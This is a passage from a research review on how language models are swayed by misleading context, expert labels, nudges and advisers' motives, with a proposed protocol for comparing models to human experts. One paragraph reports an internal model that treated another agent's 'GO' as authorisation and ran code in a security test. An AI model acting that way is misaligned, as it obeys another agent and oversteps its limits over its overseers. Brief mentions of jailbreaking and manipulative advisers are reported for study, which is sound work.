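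More capable models are not always harder to mislead, even when they can show their working. On MIST, Claude Opus 4.7 has a higher misled rate than Claude Haiku 4.5, although Opus scores higher without context. Qwen2.5-14B does no better than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B (22.9% and 20.1%). Training aimed at the problem can matter more than size. Sun and colleagues' method, SCOPE, cut the misled rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 35.0% to 16.3%.

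### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

Researchers write the wrong hints in these tests to be plausible and put one in every misleading prompt. Real documents are often right, and many of their errors are easy to spot or irrelevant to the question.

The rates are still useful if one knows roughly how often real context is wrong. On MIST, correct context raises GPT-5.5's accuracy by 2.5 points and misleading context lowers it by 9.9. If all context were either correct or misleading, it would help GPT-5.5 on balance as long as less than about 20% of it was misleading. For Claude Opus 4.7, which gains 2.1 points and loses 23.4, the limit is about 8%. The limit is higher for models with more to learn from context. It is about 37% for Qwen2.5-3B, which answers only 75.6% of the questions correctly without context. By the same reasoning, the limit should be higher on difficult questions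 that even the best models often get wrong.

Tests with planted errors can also understate the risk from misleading context. The passages in MisleadQA are single claims that state their year, place or entity outright. Wang and colleagues expect mismatches to be harder to notice in long documents that leave such details implicit. Medical records also contain unplanted errors, and Linzmayer and Elhadad describe how a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. A model given several notes with the same error may treat them as independent confirmation. Tests with a single misleading sentence do not measure this effect.

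## How the named source changes what a model believes

Whether a wrong answer misleads a model depends partly on the source named in the prompt. Sun and colleagues' MIST test deliberately leaves this factor out. Other researchers have measured how much the name itself matters by keeping the suggestion the same and changing the name attached to it.

### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three categories. In one version of the prompt, for example, the user said they had asked nine domain experts, who had all answered no. Other versions credited the answer to friends or to other language models. The researchers chose the reported answer at random, so each source was right about half the time.

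| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These error rates include mistakes the models would have made without a suggestion, so they overstate how often the models were misled. On reading comprehension, the models got 10% to 12% of questions wrong without any suggestion. Wrong answers attributed to nine models raised the error rate by about 5 points, and wrong answers attributed to nine experts raised it by about 25. The expert label also made the models more likely to follow right answers.

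Friends had about as much influence as other models, so the experts' advantage seems to come from their expertise and not from being human. The experiment had no "expert" models, which would have tested this directly.

In a second experiment, one person and one model gave opposite answers. The four models rarely changed their first answer. When they did on reading comprehension, they sided with the person 91% of the time if the person was a human expert, but only 40% of the time if the person was a friend, siding more often with the other model.

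For Llama, whose answer probabilities were available, the researchers also measured log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. On reading comprehension, nine experts who wrongly disagreed shifted the log-odds by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine models and 2.31 for nine friends. An ideal observer would make the first shift if the experts' errors were independent and each expert was right about 71% of the time, since 9 × ln(0.71/0.29) is about 8. The corresponding accuracies are 60% for other models and 56% for friends. None of these accuracies is unreasonably high for a single adviser, but the differences between them have a larger effect when nine advisers agree. Real experts often make the same mistakes, so treating nine of them as independent would give their agreement too much weight.

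### Higher rank, more influence

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested finer distinctions of rank on 11 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. After each multiple-choice question, they added one line stating that a particular person thought one of the options was right. On maths questions, the person was a high-school student, an undergraduate, a graduate student or a professor. The medical and legal questions used similar rankings of people.

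The clearest results come from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on medical exam questions. It answered 54.3% of them correctly without an endorsement, and the table shows the percentage-point changes from that score.

| Endorser | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
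| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The line never included reasons. Accuracy fell further when the first-year student was right than when the student was wrong, which would make sense if the model took a beginner's support for an option as evidence against it.

The model also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option. Entropy rose by 0.13 when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and fell by 0.26 when a physician did. These figures include both right and wrong answers, but about 81% of the answers after the physician's endorsement were wrong, so the model's increased confidence would have misled anyone using it to catch errors.

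The researchers took each model's most probable option letter without letting it reason, so the results provide little evidence about models that can work through a question. On the maths questions, the models scored only 18% to 36% without an endorsement, which is close to guessing, and Qwen-2.5-14B scored 11 points higher after a professor endorsed a wrong answer. The evidence that models defer more to sources with more authority is better in medicine and law.

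Labeling a source as an expert may affect a model partly through the same internal feature as an expert's writing style. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on unlabeled correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity on the test questions, experts' endorsements of wrong answers did less harm.

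### Clinicians and neighbours

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, presented 1,035 medical cases to seven models a few findings at a time and asked for a diagnosis without answer options. They then gave each model a wrong diagnosis and asked it to reconsider. They attributed the wrong diagnosis to several experienced clinicians in one version and to several neighbours with no medical training in the other. The models could decline to answer, which counted as incorrect.

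| Model | No advice | Neighbours' wrong advice | Clinicians' wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% |

The gap was largest on a set of 99 dermatology cases, where average accuracy was 61.0% after the neighbours' advice and 34.1% after the clinicians'. Across all cases, the clinicians' advice turned roughly 15% of GPT-5-mini's right diagnoses and 50% of MedGemma-27B's into wrong ones. The neighbours' advice did this to about 2% of each model's right diagnoses.

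The last four models in the table specialise in medicine, and they gave way to clinicians far more than the general-purpose models did. They may have learned from medical text that clinicians are usually right. But the researchers did not compare the same model before and after medical training, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

These gaps overstate the effect of the label, because the two versions also differed in wording. The clinicians had "independently reviewed this case" and "concluded" what the diagnosis was, while the neighbours "agreed that they think" so. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source in a control with GPT-5-mini, accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with lay people, a gap of 7 points instead of 14. The label alone may therefore account for about half of the original difference for this model. The researchers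 did not run the control on the medical models, which had the largest gaps.

Deferring to clinicians also helped when they were right. When four out of five backed the right diagnosis and one backed the wrong one, Med42-8B's accuracy rose to 84.7%. Part of this gain came simply from having the right diagnosis named in the advice. In a separate control, the model scored 66.1% when the advice named both diagnoses without saying how many clinicians supported each, and 91.6% when four of the five supported the right one.

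The type of document may also make a claim seem more authoritative. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how 20 models respond to false medical claims. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports more than 3.4 million prompts, although Mount Sinai's own account mentions nine models and over a million prompts. The models accepted false claims more often in hospital discharge notes than in social-media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* says several models accepted a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

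This comparison is weaker evidence about sources because the claims also differed. The researchers inserted an invented recommendation into each discharge note, whereas the social-media material was common health myths. A model has probably seen many rebuttals of a common myth in training, but none of a newly invented recommendation. Putting the same claim in both kinds of document would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim.

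### Trust in people and in algorithms

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapted two experiments on algorithm aversion in humans. In the first, eight models available in mid-2024 rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight gave human experts higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points.

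In the second experiment, the same models saw ten past predictions by an expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes, then had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half the trials. A model that followed the records would have bet on each about equally often. Instead, the models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks, and chose it about 70% of the time for predicting students' performance. When the human had the better record, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time and the larger ones about 26%, according to the researchers' statistical model. The labels "human" and "algorithm" affected the bets, since the models showed no consistent preference between two algorithms with arbitrary names.

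The models rated human experts as more trustworthy, then often bet against them even when the experts had the better record. The experiments differ in more than the form of the question, since only the second shows how well each predictor has done. But they suggest that whom a model says it trusts doesn't reliably predict whose advice it will follow. The bets also differ from those of Dietvorst and colleagues' human participants, who avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

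Both biases had largely disappeared when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average trust in experts and algorithms was nearly equal, and all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. In the betting experiment, the estimated chance that a smaller model would pick the human when the human had the better record rose from about 31% to 93%. A slight preference for algorithms remained, but it fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for algorithm aversion in language models therefore comes from 2024 models, which showed it only in their ratings.

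This seems to contradict Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models prefer human experts to other language models, but the wording may explain much of the difference. The 2024 models trusted the algorithm less when Bo and colleagues called it an "LLM agent" and more when they called it an expert algorithm.

### Advisers with something to gain

"Motivational vigilance" means considering a speaker's incentives when deciding how far to believe them. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) suggests that sycophancy can be seen as a failure of this ability, and so can jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules.

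In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models discount claims from people with something to gain, such as salespeople. In controlled tests, the models' judgements correlated at about 0.9 with the expected pattern, according to a summary by AI Paper Notes. The language models' judgements were also closer to people's than a rational model's calculations were. But the correlation fell below 0.2 on sponsored YouTube content, and prompting raised it only to 0.31.

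One likely reason for the drop is that a short test draws attention to the speaker's incentive, whereas in a long promotional text the model has to detect it. Even the high correlations show only that a model gives more weight to disinterested speakers than to interested ones, not that it discounts the interested ones enough. A model that always made a tenth of the proper adjustment could still have a perfect correlation.

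*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to infer the adviser's motive from the advice. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, worked as agents, choosing actions in a task instead of answering a question. They had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best genuine offer in an online marketplace, or choose the one safe repair for a piece of software. Another model, GPT-5, made suggestions. It had the right solution and instructions either to help or to mislead. The researchers told the agents only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

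On average, the agents completed about 71% of the tasks alone, 91% with a helpful adviser and 31% with a malicious one. When the researchers asked the same models to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1, helpful suggestions averaged 0.54 and malicious ones −0.47. The agents could often recognise a harmful suggestion, but did not use this ability enough when choosing what to do. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training models to satisfy users has made them too trusting, though they did not test this. The averages are imprecise because there were only 24 tasks.

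Warning the agents that a suggestion might be manipulative raised their success by 18 percentage points with the malicious adviser but lowered it by 16 with the helpful one. If the two kinds of adviser were equally common, the warning would raise average success only from about 61% to 62%, which is still lower than the agents' success with no adviser.

### When a label deserves deference

Deferring to advice labeled as an expert's makes sense if the label is probably genuine and the expert is more likely than the judge to be right. It is a mistake if the judge has no good reason to believe the label, or could have checked the content and did not.

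Deferring to physicians was reasonable for the DeepSeek model in Mammen and colleagues' study. A physician's endorsement raised the model's accuracy by 38.1 points when the physician was right and lowered it by 35.6 points when the physician was wrong, so endorsements would improve accuracy overall if physicians were right more than 48% of the time. Real physicians probably do better than that on medical exam questions.

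Without advice, MedGemma-27B was right on 61.4% of cases in ROUNDS and Qwen3-4B on 45.6%, so MedGemma had less to gain from deferring. Yet its accuracy fell by 36 points after the clinicians' wrong advice, compared with 8 for Qwen.

Labels in a prompt are also easy to fake. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer to a question with two options, and someone labelled as a physician disagrees. Suppose also that real physicians are right 90% of the time on such questions, while advice under a false label is right half the time. The judge should switch only if more than 75% of physician labels are genuine. If advice under a false label is always wrong, because people use false labels only to mislead, this threshold rises to about 89%.

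Robinson and colleagues describe a security test in July 2026 in which one of OpenAI's internal models didn't check where its authority came from. The model had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board that the agents had improvised, and the model treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

When the judge can check the content, the source should matter much less. In Bajaj and Tiganj's reading questions, the prompt included the relevant passage, so the models had better evidence than the experts' bare answer.

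In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check statistics they are able to check. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimate. In some versions, one source described a sound method but reported an impossible result, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they found the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the discussions, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, even when the other three sources disagreed. Lack of knowledge explains part of this influence, because the average covers three subjects, including a marketing example whose flaw the models rarely found even in isolation.

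Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that it produced general scepticism instead of better judgement, but their figures are more encouraging. On a scale like the weight on advice, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. It relied less on good evidence too, but the difference between the two grew from 0.01 to 0.22. The difference also grew in the other five models, although three of them relied more on valid statistics without relying much less on impossible ones. Such a checklist is hard to use in practice, because whoever writes it has to know in advance which flaws to look for.

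## Putting people and models through the same test

The physicians in the CORA experiment by Chanda and colleagues gave up 35.4% of their right answers after wrong advice. On MIST, GPT-5.5 gave up 10.5%. The two tests have too little in common to support the conclusion that the model is much harder to mislead than a physician.

### Why the two rates are not comparable

GPT-5.5's misled rate differs from the physicians' by 24.9 points, but they answered different questions, which could explain the whole gap. The model's rate varies slightly more than that, by 25.7 points, between types of MIST question.

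The wrong advice was different too. CORA's wrong answers were mistakes a language model made on its own, probably on harder questions, and they came with citations. MIST's annotators planted a wrong answer for every question, including the easy ones. CORA was also right most of the time, so trusting it usually led to the right answer. MIST has as many misleading versions as correct ones, so its context deserves less trust.

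Finally, only the physicians had committed to a first answer before they saw the advice. This probably made them harder to mislead, because people tend to stay with an answer they know is theirs. Harder questions probably had the opposite effect, and we can't tell how far the two effects cancel out. The physicians' rate also comes from only 48 decisions. Even if those decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 50%.

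### A game in which models followed cues more than people did

A better comparison gives both sides the same task. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game that psychologists had already tried on people. The player chooses between baskets that hold different numbers of several prizes. The player knows how many points each prize is worth, but has to spend points to reveal how many of that prize a basket holds. The player does well by finding a valuable basket without spending too many points.

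Some rounds include a nudge, a change in how the options appear that steers the choice without removing any option. The game may offer one basket as the default, suggest a basket, or highlight one prize by making its numbers cheaper to reveal. The researchers gave the models the screen as a text table and compared them with people on matched rounds.

The 2025 preprint tested eight models, and the final version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), tested 14. The table shows the final version's results as reported in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), except for the models' range for early suggestions, which comes from the preprint.

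| Nudge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | 99–100% for several |
| Took a random basket suggested at the start | 35% | 62–99% |
| Switched to a basket suggested after they had chosen | 25% | 7–13% for some |
| Followed a highlight on an unhelpful prize | 57% | 83–100% for most |

Taking a random suggestion can be a good choice. The suggested basket was no better than the others on average, but the game revealed that basket's highest number for free, and a player who sees a high number may do well to take that basket. Earnings are therefore a better measure than acceptance of how well a player handles suggestions. In the preprint, people earned about 171 points per round without a suggestion and 172 with an early one. GPT-4o also earned 171 without a suggestion, but at most 159 with an early one.

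Readily accepting defaults helped the models, because the default was the basket with the most prizes in total, which was often a good choice. Claude 3 Haiku took it essentially every time, and its earnings rose from 148 points to 180. People accepted it less often, and their earnings rose from 161 to 175. But readily accepting early suggestions lost the models points, so the acceptance rate alone would not show whether accepting helped.

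The results on highlighting suggest that people were more selective than the models. In the preprint, people looked first at the highlighted prize 81% of the time, more often than most models did. But when the highlighted prize was unhelpful, they looked at it less often than any model did. This comparison is rough because some models often chose a basket without revealing anything.

A model could follow suggestions more or less often than people, depending on when the suggestions came. In the preprint, Gemini 1.5 Flash followed 62% of early suggestions, compared with 37% for people. Once it had chosen a basket, it followed 13% of late suggestions, compared with 34% for people. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma, which followed opposing advice far less often when its first answer was visible to it.

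The final version also tested newer models that reason at length before acting. In some settings, these models responded to nudges about as much as people did, but not consistently. According to Dolan, the researchers estimate that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much as using standard models. The game is artificial, but in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the same group found that agents are also sensitive to nudges when they shop online.

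### Labels that swayed people more than models

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found people easier to sway than models. They asked 505 adults in the United States to read 32 comments on news articles and rate how logical each one was, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Four groups each saw all the comments under a single label, which named the author as a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. People with AI assistance had actually written all the comments, so the labels gave no information about how logical each one was.

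Three models rated the same comments under the same labels. The table shows average ratings. The models' ratings are averaged across all the labels. People's ratings of sound comments are too, and the label made little difference to those ratings.

| Who rated the comments | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "AI" | 3.84 | 2.53 | 1.31 |
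| People, "AI with human assistance" | 3.84 | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| People, "human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| People, "human with AI assistance" | 3.84 | 3.37 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The "human" label raised people's ratings of bad arguments by almost a full point but left their ratings of sound ones about the same, so people became worse at telling good arguments from bad. The models' ratings hardly depended on the label.

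However, a model can be steady without being good at the task. People who saw no label separated sound comments from fallacies by a wider margin than any of the three models did. The margin is only a rough measure of how well people or models tell the two apart, because a model that uses a narrow part of the scale will have a small margin even if it ranks the comments well.

Participants who saw either of the labels that put the human first finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others. They may have checked the arguments less carefully because they trusted the author. The procedure may also explain part of the contrast with the models, because each participant rated 32 comments in a row under one label, while a model saw each comment separately.

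### Why the two studies disagree

A suggested basket is a recommendation, and accepting it finishes the task, whereas an authorship label recommends nothing and leaves the reader to choose a rating. Bajaj and Tiganj, and separately Mammen and colleagues, found that models followed wrong answers more often when those answers were labelled as coming from an expert. Nahar and colleagues' labels claimed no expertise, so their result does not show that models ignore sources in general.

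The two tasks also differ in how easily the judge can check the content. A comment contains everything the reader needs to spot the fallacy, whereas the game hides the relevant numbers and charges for revealing each one. A cue is more tempting when the content is harder to check. Reading 32 arguments closely takes effort for people, which may be why they relied on the label and the models did not. If this is right, models should become more sensitive to labels when part of the argument is hidden, and people should become less sensitive when they have to restate the argument before rating it, though neither study tested this.

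The results also depend on which models are tested. The nudge study included models as old as GPT-3.5, while the three in the fallacy study were much more recent. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much a clinician's wrong reasoning affected models on 61 published medical cases. The wrong reasoning made GPT-4o 29.8 percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing at its highest setting. These differences are large, so a finding that "models" are easier or harder to sway than people may hold only for the models and settings tested.

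### What comparisons with experts have found

Neither study tested credentialed experts. No published study appears to have given such experts and language models the same right and wrong advice on the same questions. The closest studies kept the case the same and changed a potentially misleading feature other than advice.

*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) compared ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, with 265 medical residents who had diagnosed the same written cases in earlier experiments. Some cases contained misleading details. For example, a patient with stomach cancer had a father with a stomach ulcer and took painkillers that can cause ulcers. Details like these, or a description of the patient as disruptive, reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points for the residents and 21 for ChatGPT, a difference within the margin of error.

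In other experiments, the misleading material was a task, given before the cases, about a disease that resembled the ones in them. The residents' accuracy fell by 15 points, while GPT-4's did not change. That result comes from only 12 cases and a model that is now very old, but it shows that one model can be misled as easily as doctors by one kind of material and be unaffected by another.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested US federal judges and GPT-4o on a war-crimes appeal in which the defendant was either remorseful or defiant, a detail the designers considered legally irrelevant. When precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it every time for the defiant defendant but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 96% of runs for one defendant and 100% for the other. The study had only 31 judges, divided between four versions of the case.

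*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) came closer to a test of advice. GPT-5 and 61 federal judges read the same file on a car accident, which included a brief from each side, so one brief always argued for the wrong state's law. By the study's definition, the judges followed the law 52% of the time and GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. Sympathy for one party swayed neither the judges nor GPT-5. But everyone saw both briefs, so the study cannot show whether the wrong brief misled anyone. The judges may have departed from the law to avoid one state's cap on the victim's compensation, since they tended to choose the other state's law.

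Physicians appear steadier than models in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but the analysis favours them. Ten physicians and five models decided what care patients needed, and the researchers varied the patient's gender or the tone of the description. In one analysis, the physicians' accuracy barely changed (up 0.8 points), while the models' fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points. It included only cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same, which almost guarantees that physicians will look steady. The physicians' majority decisions on the original cases also served as the correct answers.

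### A protocol for a fair comparison

Reports of human baselines often omit details that readers need to judge a comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that work with images and text. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit.

Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in model evaluation in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, has similar items. Researchers who follow it report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. These items apply to any human baseline, but a test of advice requires further choices.

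Researchers should define experts by qualification and current practice, measure their accuracy without advice, and report results by level of experience. This prevents a study from presenting trainees or confident amateurs as experts. Wolczynski and colleagues' finance study identified "experts" only by how highly they rated their own skills, and most of the residents in Schmidt and colleagues' study were in their first two years of training.

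**Sample size.** The misled rate is calculated only from answers that were correct before the person or model received wrong advice. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study qualified. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misled rates of 35% and 25%, researchers need about 330 such answers from experts and another 330 from models. If each expert answers 30 questions, gets 70% right alone and receives wrong advice on half, each provides about 10. Reaching 330 would then take 32 experts if all the answers were independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, and even a correlation of 0.1 between them raises the number to about 60.

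When a study is too small to detect an effect, readers can mistake its null result for resistance. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, found that neither the order of information nor an irrelevant photograph significantly swayed 35 disability-assessment experts or seven models. They acknowledge that the samples were small and the changes may have been too subtle.

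Running a model many times does not solve this problem. Posner and Saran explain in their first study that differences between runs of one model are purely random, so a statistical test on them measures only how stable that model is. Researchers who treat 200 runs as 200 independent experts will be far too confident in the result. They need to test the model on several hundred different questions, which they can divide among the experts.

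Experts and models should read the same text, with the same advice from the same named source. In the war-crimes study, the trial judgment and precedent were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries while the federal judges had the full documents. Any difference between them could have come from the summaries. Researchers should also randomly assign each question to right, wrong, irrelevant or no advice, and show each expert only one version of it. They should include both natural and planted errors in the wrong advice and report the results separately, so that nobody mistakes a difference in how plausible the errors are for a difference in judgement.

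People who do not take part in the test should decide the correct answers beforehand. Otherwise, the human group is graded against its own opinion, as in Gourabathina and colleagues' study. Questions with a factual answer are safest. Posner and Saran note that one of the legal standards in the car-accident case may have left room for discretion, so some apparent errors could be defensible decisions.

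**The share of wrong advice.** People and models should receive the same share of wrong advice and the same information about the adviser's reliability. It helps to test two shares, such as 10% and 50%, because a judge who distrusts all advice can look skilled when half of it is wrong, and a judge who copies all advice can look skilled when almost all of it is right. A judge who trusts selectively should do well in both conditions. The lower share requires more experts or more questions, since each expert in the earlier example would provide only about two answers that count towards the misled rate.

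Experts should earn more for accurate final answers, so that researchers don't mistake lack of effort for gullibility. Participants in the fallacy study received a flat $4 for about 26 minutes, while players of the basket game earned one cent for every 30 points, or about six cents in a typical round. Payment gives a model no incentive, but its prompt can state the same scoring rule that the experts see.

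Half of the experts and half of the model's sessions should answer before seeing any advice, and that first answer should stay visible. The other half should see the advice from the start, and researchers can compare their accuracy with that of a group that gets no advice. Both conditions are necessary, as Gemini 1.5 Flash's results show. It would have looked more compliant than people in a test with only early suggestions, and less compliant in a test with only late ones. Another group of experts and another set of model sessions should reconsider their first answers without any advice, so that researchers don't attribute ordinary inconsistency to the advice.

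Misled rates cover different questions for different judges, so researchers should also report the rates for people and models on the questions that both usually answer correctly without advice. Otherwise, a model could look resistant just because it found the questions easier.

The main test should not reveal the correct answers until the end, because feedback changed how often the students in Jones and colleagues' study followed wrong advice. If people get feedback and the model answers every question in a new session, only the people can learn from the adviser's record. To study learning, researchers should give people feedback and include the earlier questions, advice and correct answers in the model's conversation.

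Experts should have enough time to check the advice, and they and the models should have the same reference material. The federal judges in the car-accident study had 50 minutes, while GPT-5 had no time limit, so time pressure may account for some of the judges' errors. For a model, the closest equivalent to time is how much reasoning it may do before answering. Researchers should test at least two reasoning settings and state which, because a result from the lowest setting could make a capable model seem easily misled.

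## Whether human performance should set the target

A fair comparison can show whether a model handles advice better or worse than a group of experts, but judging whether either is good enough requires a target. Developers could aim for a model that matches the average expert, the best experts or an ideal observer, or one that does the least expected harm in a particular use. The same model can meet one of these targets and fail another, mainly because the targets differ in how much weight they give to abandoning a right answer after wrong advice versus rejecting right advice.

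### Matching the average expert

If a model takes over work from experts, the people who depend on that work should not end up worse off. A clinic that replaces a dermatologist's judgement with a model's could reasonably require the model to do no worse than the dermatologist did when given the same advice. A study can test whether a model meets this target.

Courts also usually judge a doctor accused of negligence by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Great Britain has extended this approach to machines in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the core aim is for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) sought views on draft principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise on this basis.

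A careful and competent driver is not the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A reasonably competent doctor is not a statistical average either. If physicians in an experiment give up a third of their right answers after wrong advice, that does not make this error rate an acceptable standard of care. The Act also aims to improve road safety overall, which is closer to reducing harm than to matching human drivers.

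People might accept a machine more readily if it meets a standard they already apply to one another. But algorithm aversion can persist even when a machine outperforms a person, so matching experts may not be enough to win trust.

### Matching the best experts

The best human results show what is possible with the information available. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion they were given was wrong. A target based on the average of all the radiologists would be lower than what some of them had already achieved.

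Skill also varies widely in ordinary practice. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, describes a study of radiologists by Chan and Gentzkow. The radiologists received pneumonia cases at random, so differences between their patients could not explain their results. The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient returned to the emergency room within ten days of a negative diagnosis and then tested positive. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia and 78% of the variation in missed cases.

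Chan and Gentzkow warn that standardising care may be ineffective or even counterproductive when skill varies widely. The same concern applies to models, because making a model accept advice as often as the best experts do would not give it their ability to tell which advice is right.

It is also hard to identify the best experts. In Chanda and colleagues' CORA experiment, each physician answered correctly and then received wrong advice only about once on average. That is too little data to tell which physicians were best at resisting wrong advice, and those with perfect scores may just have been lucky.

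Even the best experts may not perform well enough to set the target for a model. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that knowing more than most people isn't enough to make someone an expert. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, someone who avoids a few of the common mistakes is still not an expert. By the same reasoning, a model that beats every human participant on a task may still be too unreliable to use.

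### Problems with any human target

Human performance depends on the conditions of the test. The students in Jones and colleagues' study, for example, were misled at very different rates depending on the model's track record and whether they got feedback, so there is no single human rate to copy. If the target came from people who worked with a reliable adviser, a model that matched it would trust a poor adviser too much.

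Experts also reject good advice and accept bad advice, so a model that matched them would make both mistakes. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a good reason not to assume that expertise removes bias, but it is too pessimistic about misleading advice, since experience reduced the influence of wrong suggestions in several of the medical studies.

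An error in one widely used model can also affect all its users. If five physicians each have a 20% chance of accepting a piece of wrong advice and decide independently, the chance that at least three accept it is about 6%. Real physicians are less independent than this because they share textbooks and training, but five copies of one model with the same 20% chance may all accept the advice or all reject it. If so, a majority vote among them leaves the risk at 20%.

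Goldman explains why agreement between copies is weak evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. An outsider who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from a follower's agreement, however reliable the guru is. If adviser X believes a claim H, the agreement of adviser Y adds support only if

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

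Y must therefore have some chance of avoiding X's mistakes. A colleague who examines the patient separately has that chance, but a second session with the same model may not.

People can also try repeatedly to mislead a model. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. A physician would probably become suspicious well before the twentieth attempt, but a model that starts each session afresh has no record of the earlier attempts. A misled rate that is excellent for a physician could therefore be too high for a model that anyone can use.

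### Cues that AI advice does not carry

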